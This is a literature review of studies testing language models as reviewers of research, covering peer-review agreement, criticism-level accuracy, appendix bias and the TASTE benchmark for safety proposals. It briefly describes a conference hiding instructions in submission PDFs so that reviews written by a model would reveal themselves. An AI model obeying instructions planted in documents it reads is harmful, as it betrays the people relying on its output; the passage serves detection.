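More recent models can clearly detect some differences in quality. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The papers were split equally among rejects, posters (the standard form of acceptance) and orals (the small group selected for talks). To keep topics from driving the scores, the researchers matched each oral with a poster and a reject on a similar subject.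 They also removed any sign of the decision and blocked the models from searching the web.

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, with medians of 6 and 4 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 for Gemini. Gemini also gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. None of the models scored orals significantly higher than posters, whereas the median human rating rose from 4.0 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

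GPT-5.4 and Claude recognised acceptable papers more easily than outstanding ones. Each gave posters and orals the same median score, and both rated the orals lower than the humans did. However, the human ratings had an unfair advantage because the conference used them to choose the orals. They were also averages of several people's scores, which can register smaller differences than one coarse score from a model. The test statistics in the paper fit a sample of 150 papers, not 300, so the study may have missed a modest difference.

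*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for published articles. From titles and abstracts, several models could separate the articles that experts had recommended from the rest, especially after training on examples. They were much worse at distinguishing several levels of quality. This could be a serious weakness in a speedup study. If competent researchers work in both arms, few of the write-ups will be plainly unacceptable, and the arms may differ in how good the rest are.

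Some models can't even make the coarse distinction reliably, because they score almost every paper highly. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models score the full text of papers from OpenReview, where ICLR and other conferences publish their reviews. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and Akella and colleagues put the inflation at 3 to 5 points.

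The models were off by about 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers that humans had rated 7 or higher, and by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 3 or lower. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, so the smaller errors don't mean that the models were good at judging strong papers. In a separate test that used only titles, keywords and abstracts, the best of five models had a correlation of 0.15 with the human scores, and Llama 3.3 70B had none.

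Akella and colleagues also found that the models' scores tracked later citations more closely than they tracked the human scores. A model's disagreement with reviewers is therefore not always a sign of bad judgement. However, models trained after those papers came out may have scored them using training data that showed which ones became famous.

The open-weight models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested also gave high scores. Their averages for the original ICLR papers were 6.3 for GLM 4.7, 7.1 for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen3 VL, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.5 and 4.7 for Claude. All the open-weight models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. In a speedup study, scores this high would leave little room for better papers to score higher.

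### A comparison with paid experts

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, whereas conference reviewers are often overworked volunteers. The Unjournal publishes the experts' ratings, which place each paper on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, overall and on six specific criteria. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as the experts and each paper's PDF in a single prompt. They compared its ratings with the experts' on 45 papers.

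The rank correlation between GPT-5 Pro's overall rating and the average expert rating was 0.517, compared with 0.432 between two individual experts. Like Lu and colleagues' comparison, this one is unequal, because the model is compared with an average of 1.9 experts per paper and each expert with only one other. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this, which lowers GPT-5 Pro's correlation to 0.444, practically the same as between two experts.

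This is the closest any of these studies comes to the test in premise 1, and the model passes it. But the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.66 for the expert figure and 0.26 to 0.70 for GPT-5 Pro's uncorrected figure, so the model could be noticeably better or worse than a second expert. Klotzbücher and colleagues also can't rule out that its training data included some of the papers, or discussions of them.

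Other measures give different answers on the same papers:

- *Ordinary (Pearson) correlation*, which takes the size of the gaps into account, was 0.342 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.565 between experts.
- *Mean score distance* was 10.3 points for GPT-5 Pro and 11.0 between experts.
- *Strictness* differed as well. GPT-5 Pro's average rating was 80.6, compared with 74.2 for the experts.

GPT-5 Pro agrees with experts slightly better than they agree with each other when agreement is measured by the distance between ratings, but much less when it is measured by Pearson correlation. This is probably because the model usually gave milder ratings to papers that experts thought were very good or very bad. Milder ratings keep the distances small and hardly affect the order of the papers, but they lose the big gaps that the experts saw between papers.

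The results also varied by criterion. For methods, GPT-5 Pro's rank correlation with the expert average was 0.54, compared with 0.36 between two experts. For claims and evidence, the figures were 0.39 and 0.40. They aren't corrected for the fact that the expert average is easier to match than a single expert's ratings, so the model probably did somewhat worse than a second expert on this criterion. On open science, which covers things like sharing data, the experts' ratings were uncorrelated (−0.03), so there was no common expert view for the model to agree with.

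An early presentation from the same project, *Public Research Evaluation*, reported a rank correlation of 0.67 on 40 papers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement at chance level, was only 0.12, so again the order matched well but the scores did not. The rank correlation fell to 0.52 in the later version, which shows how unstable such figures are with so few papers.

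Klotzbücher and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they used one prompt, one run and no tools. That seems reasonable for economics papers but is less clear for safety research, since the TASTE figures for safety proposals were much less favourable to the models.

### AI use among the human reviewers

All of these studies treat the human scores as independent of AI, which was no longer a safe assumption by 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions and almost 18,000 reviewers. The conference had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models altogether. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

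Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. For papers under the conservative policy, which banned language models, Pangram classified 52.2% of the reviews as human-written and found signs of AI in the rest. Under the permissive policy, it classified 37.0% as human-written.

This doesn't mean that models judged half of the papers, because Pangram makes mistakes and detectors often flag reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. But some reviewers did use models for part of the judgement. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, a category that includes asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for an assessment of its quality. The true rates may be higher,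 since responding was voluntary and the conference excluded reviewers it had already caught.

The conference organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. This exposed about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose authors had broken that policy as reviewers.

If a model wrote or shaped the "human" score, agreement between that score and an AI reviewer is partly agreement between two models. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They took papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and moved a random 10% of them to the conservative one. The average score was 3.31 out of 6 for the papers they moved and 3.32 for the others, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. They also randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and compared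 reviews of the same 940 papers. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points, with a confidence interval of about ±0.07.

This is more reassuring if the policies greatly changed how many reviewers used language models. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using one, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If those reports are accurate, using a model shifted the average score by no more than about 0.1 points. But according to Pangram, the share of human-written reviews differed by only 13 percentage points between the two randomised groups. If that figure is accurate, the experiment could have missed a half-point shift in the score of each review that involved AI.

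The average could also stay the same if models raised the scores of some papers and lowered those of others, which could move the "human" ranking closer to the models' own. Kim and colleagues did not compare the reviewers' scores with those of an AI reviewer, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

Researchers who test AI reviewers therefore face a trade-off. Reviews from ICLR 2022 predate ChatGPT, so people wrote them, but today's models may have seen the decisions during training. The ICLR 2026 papers in the studies by Macharla Vasu and colleagues and by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez were new to the models, but some of their human reviewers may have used AI. A speedup study can avoid both problems if experts score its unpublished write-ups without using AI, though the ICML survey suggests that forbidding AI use will not be enough to ensure this.

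## Whether the criticisms are correct and important

An AI reviewer can give a paper the same score as an expert for different reasons. Suppose a paper presents a detector for lies told by a language model. An expert gives it 4 out of 10 because the researchers tested the detector only on the kind of lie they had trained it to catch. An AI reviewer also gives it a 4, but because the paper has no error bars and cites too little earlier work. A study of verdict-level agreement would count this as agreement. If the researchers then used AI to add error bars and citations, the AI reviewer would raise its score but the expert would not. A speedup study that relied on the AI reviewer would report an improvement that the expert did not see.

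### Three questions about each criticism

Researchers can look for this problem by judging reviews one criticism at a time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did so with three questions:

- *Correctness*: does the problem exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
- *Significance*: does it matter? A criticism scores 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out.
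- *Evidence*: does the reviewer support the point well enough, for example with a quotation from the paper or another source?

Raters first judge whether a criticism is correct. If it is, they rate its significance, and if it also matters, they judge whether it has enough evidence. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

The study covered 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, most from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the manuscripts were online in the version the reviewers saw, so the models could read the same text. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. For each paper, they also picked the best and the worst human review.

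The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked as an agent, which means that it could take a series of actions before answering. It could open the supplementary files, figures and any submitted code, run commands and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that it couldn't find the final paper or its reviews. They allowed each model at most five criticisms per paper and required supporting quotations. The results, averaged over papers, were:

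| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. For GPT-5.2, the greater importance outweighed the additional errors. It led that reviewer by about 12 percentage points in fully positive criticisms, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer on that measure.

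The models' limit of five criticisms complicates the comparison. Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard it as a stricter bar for the models, but it also encourages the models to leave out minor points, while the human reviewers could list every typo. The top-rated humans wrote so much more that the scientists rated 544 of their criticisms fully positive, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, and the other two models on just over 30% each.

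The ratings are noisy. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed with the first on significance only 60% of the time. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but two people who each marked a random 89% of criticisms correct would agree about 80% of the time. This noise matters less for the averages in the table than for the rating of any single criticism.

### What the models got right and wrong

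The scientists' written comments help explain the errors. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that the research teams at CERN keep them internally and nobody expects them in a paper. Another 46 comments were about excessive or irrelevant demands.

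In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper gave an equation for that correction and explained it in seven lines. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. When an agent has read too many files, it summarises them and loses details.

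The most frequent praise was for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). GPT-5.2 compared an equation in one paper with the algorithm and the code, and showed that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had run. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

Models and humans often commented on the same parts of a paper but made different criticisms. A single AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper as 64% of a human reviewer's criticisms, compared with 44% for a second human. But it made the same criticism in only 27% of cases, compared with 26% for the second human. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% were fully positive.

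The complaint about field norms is the most worrying one for safety research. The field is young and its norms are less settled than those of particle physics, so a model has less material to learn them from. A model reviewer that applies general standards of reproducibility or sample size may penalise an exploratory safety paper for something experts in the area would accept.

### AI reviews against paid experts

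A more recent study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), reports a much larger advantage for AI. It used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts, mostly in the social sciences, before authors submit them to a journal. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

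Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In the matched condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI review with each of the 134 human reviews, without being told which was which. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

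The tuned reviews won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives average scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the AI reviews and 6.0 for the human ones. The gap was widest on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many human reviewers didn't mention. Web access explains much of the lead on sources, since Claude won only 62% of those comparisons without it.

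King and Worthington also had a model split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into individual claims about the manuscript and check each against the text. It marked 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims as wrong (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). A person rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. Sina reports that the model had wrongly faulted Claude in the other three.

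This seems to contradict the 45 scientists, who found the best human reviewers more accurate than the models. The results probably differ partly because the two studies used different definitions of "wrong". King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. Their check would catch the false complaint about air quality but not the unreasonable demand for more details from the physicists, because those details really were missing. The social science manuscripts also came without the large amounts of code and supplementary files in which the agents lost track, and Opus 4.8 is a newer model. Frontier models may now misread a single manuscript less often than paid experts do, but that doesn't mean they can identify which of its faults are serious.

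### Li's objections

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) doubts that the comparison was fair. Li objects that a model judged the reviews, since models reason similarly, and that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would.

King and Worthington anticipated part of the objection to an AI judge. They had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude and GPT swapped roles as reviewer and judge, AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging.

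These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 simply preferred longer reviews or AI prose. They don't test whether models share ideas about what makes a good criticism, because rewriting a review leaves its criticisms the same and swapping the judges only replaces one model with another.

Some evidence for this worry comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who turned their study into a benchmark with a model as the judge. In tests, models had agreed with the scientists' ratings about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But the AI judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists rated 60% of them that way. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The benchmark used 78 papers instead of 82, which can hardly explain the difference. An AI judge can agree with experts on most individual criticisms and still greatly exaggerate one reviewer's lead over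 another.

Li is right about the editors, who saw only the reviews. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. But Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors at least didn't know that one review in each pair came from a model.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This shows that GPT-5.5 didn't prefer the AI reviews only because it hadn't seen the paper, but it doesn't show what an editor would have thought after reading the paper. Sina emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%). But GPT-5.5 chose the AI review nearly every time, so the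 87% is almost certainly just the rate at which the editors chose the AI review (26 out of 30).

Li prefers evidence from authors and reviewers, and concludes that they generally don't think AI reviews are better. He cites a survey by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the AAAI-26 survey, however, respondents preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Li also concedes that authors might favour whichever review requires less work from them.

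The 45 scientists come closest to the judges Li wants, because they knew the subfield, worked through the paper's criticisms one by one and had no paper of their own at stake. They preferred the top-rated human to GPT-5.2 about half the time. GPT-5.2 is older than Opus 4.8, so some of the difference may be real progress, but Opus 4.8's near-perfect record with an AI judge is weak evidence that experts would see such a large gap. The evidence is weaker still for conceptual safety research, because Erz reports that almost all of King and Worthington's manuscripts were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe them as ranging from statistics to purely qualitative work.

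### Criticisms from the appendix

Thoroughness helps a reviewer win comparisons like these, and newer models are very thorough. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) for ordinary conference reviews of 800 recent papers, all with appendices of at least 15 pages. They had each model name the sections each criticism came from. Across four conferences, about half or more of the criticisms drew on the appendix.

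For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the models' criticisms involved the appendix, averaged over the four models. In human reviews of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024, before language models were likely to have had much influence, the figure was 8.4%. The high rate in models seems to be new, since the figure for GPT-5 was below 30%. Human reviews may also be changing. Their figure for ICLR 2027 was 27.6%, which suggests that some reviewers had taken criticisms from a model.

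The 62% figure overstates how much the appendix distracted the models. Ghosh and colleagues counted a criticism if any part of it relied on the appendix, and only 14% of the models' criticisms were about the appendix alone (4% for humans). Many of the other criticisms they counted compared the appendix with the main text. In one review, a model pointed out that an equation in the main text weighted a term by a variable, while the appendix reported a fixed weight of 1.0. A mismatch like that could be a real error, and few human reviewers would find it.

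The comparison has other weaknesses. The humans and the models reviewed different papers from different years, and the human sample included papers with appendices as short as 10 pages. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't check whether the criticisms were correct or useful. They argue that the models' criticisms of appendices seldom addressed a paper's central idea, but the share was similar for humans (1.4% for the models and 1.7% for humans).

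The models' omissions may matter more. The models almost never criticised a paper's opening pages, which explain the problem and its importance, whereas human reviewers often did. In a safety paper, those pages usually contain the threat model and the reason for thinking that we can learn something about more dangerous models from an experiment on today's. If that reasoning is bad, the rest of the paper may be worth little, however carefully the researchers ran their experiments.

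### From criticisms to scores

To score a paper's quality, a reviewer must judge how serious its faults are as well as find them. Suppose one paper's main experiment can't support its conclusion but it has no other faults, and another paper is sound except for six small mistakes in its appendix. A reviewer might describe all seven faults correctly and support each with a quotation, but if it treats them as equally important, it will wrongly rank the first paper above the second.

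Criticisms also leave out most of what makes research valuable. A reviewer can find little to object to in a flawless answer to an unimportant question. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, a researcher says AI is best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging novelty and significance, where its judgements sometimes border on flattery.

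*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, an early report from the Unjournal project, found that the model raised many of the same issues as the experts but gave higher ratings, with narrower ranges of uncertainty. Uniformly higher ratings would do no harm in a speedup study, but a model may also notice a serious fault and deduct too few points for it. The scores of good and bad papers then end up closer together, as they did in the project's later comparison with GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro still ranked the papers about as well as a second expert did, so a reviewer can give faults too little weight and still get the order roughly right.

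Appendices could also introduce a differential bias. AI makes it easier to run extra experiments and write them up, so papers from the AI-assisted arm may have longer appendices. A reviewer that takes off points for every fault it finds would then penalise that arm, because longer papers give it more places to find faults, while one that is impressed by extra seeds and significance tests would favour it. Ghosh and colleagues did not look at scores, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

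The other two studies didn't test scoring either. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked the models only for criticisms, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. A direct test would have experts mark the serious faults in a set of papers, then check whether an AI reviewer that finds those faults lowers its scores as much as the experts do.

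## Judging safety proposals and conceptual arguments

Almost all the evidence so far comes from papers on machine learning, economics or the natural sciences. Two datasets test models on material much closer to AI safety. TASTE, mentioned earlier, tests whether models can pick the better of two safety research proposals, and nearly every model's score was compatible with guessing. LMCA tests how well models judge the damage an objection does to an argument. The best models' ratings clearly track expert ratings, though the models fall short of the experts themselves.

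### Building TASTE

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which small teams do experimental safety research. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Redwood Research had written for it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and work out a question that might have led to it. One question is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Defences against it do well on benchmarks but in real use let through new attacks that look nothing like the test set, and the question is what research would help. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and ended up with 45.

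For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, then graded them and kept 20. An AI agent picked three of those, looking for variety and for similarity to the human-written proposals. Opus 4.6 then did further rewriting, and the final set had 135 proposals of roughly 250 words. Each one states a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an experimental approach.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, each read the question's three proposals, scored them from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 an idea worthy of a research fellow, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because all the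 proposals did that well enough. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

### How far the researchers agreed

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. They compared each preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so the rise can't come from partners persuading each other.

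Neither step did much alone. Discussion without the confidence filter left agreement at 49%, and strong confidence without discussion gave 59%. The 68% for both steps together is based on 58 comparisons, with a margin of error of about ±12 points, so it's hard to say how much the discussions added.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can't settle how well an untried technique will work, although it can quickly correct a misreading.

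Low agreement between graders can make a comparison of human and AI work meaningless. In a side experiment, researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they would probably have produced the same tie if one kind had been better. A speedup study with graders who disagree this often could easily report that AI help had not reduced quality, even if it had.

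Baig and colleagues also tried two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the fellowship in December 2025. One was about faithfulness, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The plan was to sort possible changes to the reasoning's format into categories, such as splitting up the question or making the model check its work, then test them on two models and see whether the ones that worked could be combined. The selectors ranked this proposal last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. Both came from an earlier version of the generator and aren't in TASTE. The later version's instructions to Opus 4.6 include a warning against organising ideas into invented categories, described there as the most damaging habit of AI-written proposals.

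For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74. One researcher provided the correct answer for 38 pairs and another for 27, so the benchmark mostly reflects the taste of two people.

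For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement indirectly. For each proposal, they drew a random score from someone in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the same proposal scored higher as in the original researcher's scores. For example, if the original researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, a 3 for A from one colleague and a 2 for B from another would count as agreement. Pairs with tied scores, such as two 3s, were excluded. Agreement was 77% on 85 pairs.

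This method probably underestimates agreement a little, because the order can reverse by chance if A's scorer is strict and B's is generous. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 of these. Both figures describe cases that a confident researcher found clear. Experts in a speedup study would probably agree less often, because they have to score every write-up, including those they can't decide about.

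### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest of them from July 2026. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the two proposals, and over prompts with and without the original questions. These are the results for some of the models:

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown to the model | Same question, shown to the model | Same question, hidden from the model |
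|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
| Researchers (estimated) | 77% | 76% | 82% | |

With 92 pairs, each overall score has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than that, and only narrowly. The average over all 19 models was 52%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60%, the same as Fable 5's. Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. When it had to score each proposal separately, the increase in reasoning effort raised its accuracy by the same 12 points, from 46% to 58%.

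The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also less certain than it looks. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so the 92 pairs are not independent. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. Still, most of the other models did no better on these pairs than on the full set, so TASTE gives little reason to think that premise 1 holds for safety proposals.

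The prompt made a large difference to some models' scores. The main prompt asked each model to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When the prompt instead asked for the model's own judgement, as a speedup study would, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores and comments raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. Baig and colleagues noticed that models often used the examples to form crude rules about, for instance, which training techniques a researcher seemed to like. With 92 pairs, anyone who tried enough prompts would find one that scored well by chance.

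A reader of Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores, but the models couldn't. The reply accepted this, but argued that raising the reasoning effort is a more principled way to let a model think more. The objection affects how we should read the 77%, because researchers working alone agreed with each other at close to chance too, and only their considered, confident preferences provided a usable standard for the models.

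### Order, relevance and novelty

Models often changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places. Qwen3.7-Max's estimate of the chance that a given proposal was the preferred one moved by 25 percentage points on average. Some of this was inconsistency unrelated to order, since the estimate also moved by 16 points when Baig and colleagues repeated the question in the same order. Fable 5's estimate moved by only 4 points in both cases. Averaging over the two orders removes the advantage of being first or second, but it can't create a preference if the model has none. The models that were most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

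*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used stricter scoring. It asked 14 models 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering decisions, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first option would score zero.

Models also paid too much attention to the question that a proposal was meant to answer. When two proposals answered the same question, that question drove the model's decision in 42% of the justifications, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Both the models and the researchers had been told to look past the question. Hiding it raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 of those pairs, but 17 of the 19 models scored 50% or less on them when they could see the question.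 Most scored far below 50%, meaning they usually preferred the proposal that the researcher liked less.

A direct answer can count against a proposal, and one of the recorded discussions suggests why. Two researchers were judging a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, but the other marked it down because it merely did what the question had asked for. If all the participants in a speedup study work on the same question, every comparison between their write-ups will be of the kind on which the models did worst. Hiding the assignment from the AI reviewer may help.

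In another analysis, five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgments correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty matched the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own overall preferences. Separate scores for novelty and importance might therefore be more informative than one overall score, although a weighting that suits two or three researchers may not suit others.

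Some of the disagreement between models and researchers is systematic. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) had eight models choose which direction to pursue after an existing piece of research. The models repeatedly preferred directions other than the one the researchers had recommended, and many of these preferences stayed the same when the order of the options changed. A stable preference would not average out over many write-ups, so it also bears on premise 3. But the researchers may have been wrong about what to do next, and we can't determine whether they were by comparing the models' choices with their recommendations.

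### Judgement against measured outcomes

In some kinds of research, a reviewer's prediction can be checked against a result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing methods from published papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and gave a tool for searching papers got 77% right. On questions about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

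An AI reviewer that matched these experts perfectly would have done no better than guessing. The trained model did better, but it relied on thousands of pairs with known outcomes. TASTE has no such outcomes, because nobody has carried out the projects.

Judgements of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher before anyone tried them, but afterwards the scores of the AI ideas fell by more than those of the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. A speedup study that graded proposals could therefore get a different answer from one that graded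 finished work, even if the experts were perfectly fair.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used an outcome that is easier to measure, how fast papers gather citations. The benchmark, which also appeared under the title *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, ranked 200 papers from early 2024 by the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citation count over time. Frontier models of the time predicted this ranking badly. But the benchmark's developers suspected that citation speed is a flawed measure of good research. It favours methods that many other researchers can pick up quickly, such as efficiency improvements, so a paper that exposed a serious flaw in a little-used safety technique would rank low.

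When models can run experiments and learn from the results, they do much better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each attempt, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in the TASTE results, used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

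The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the models but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

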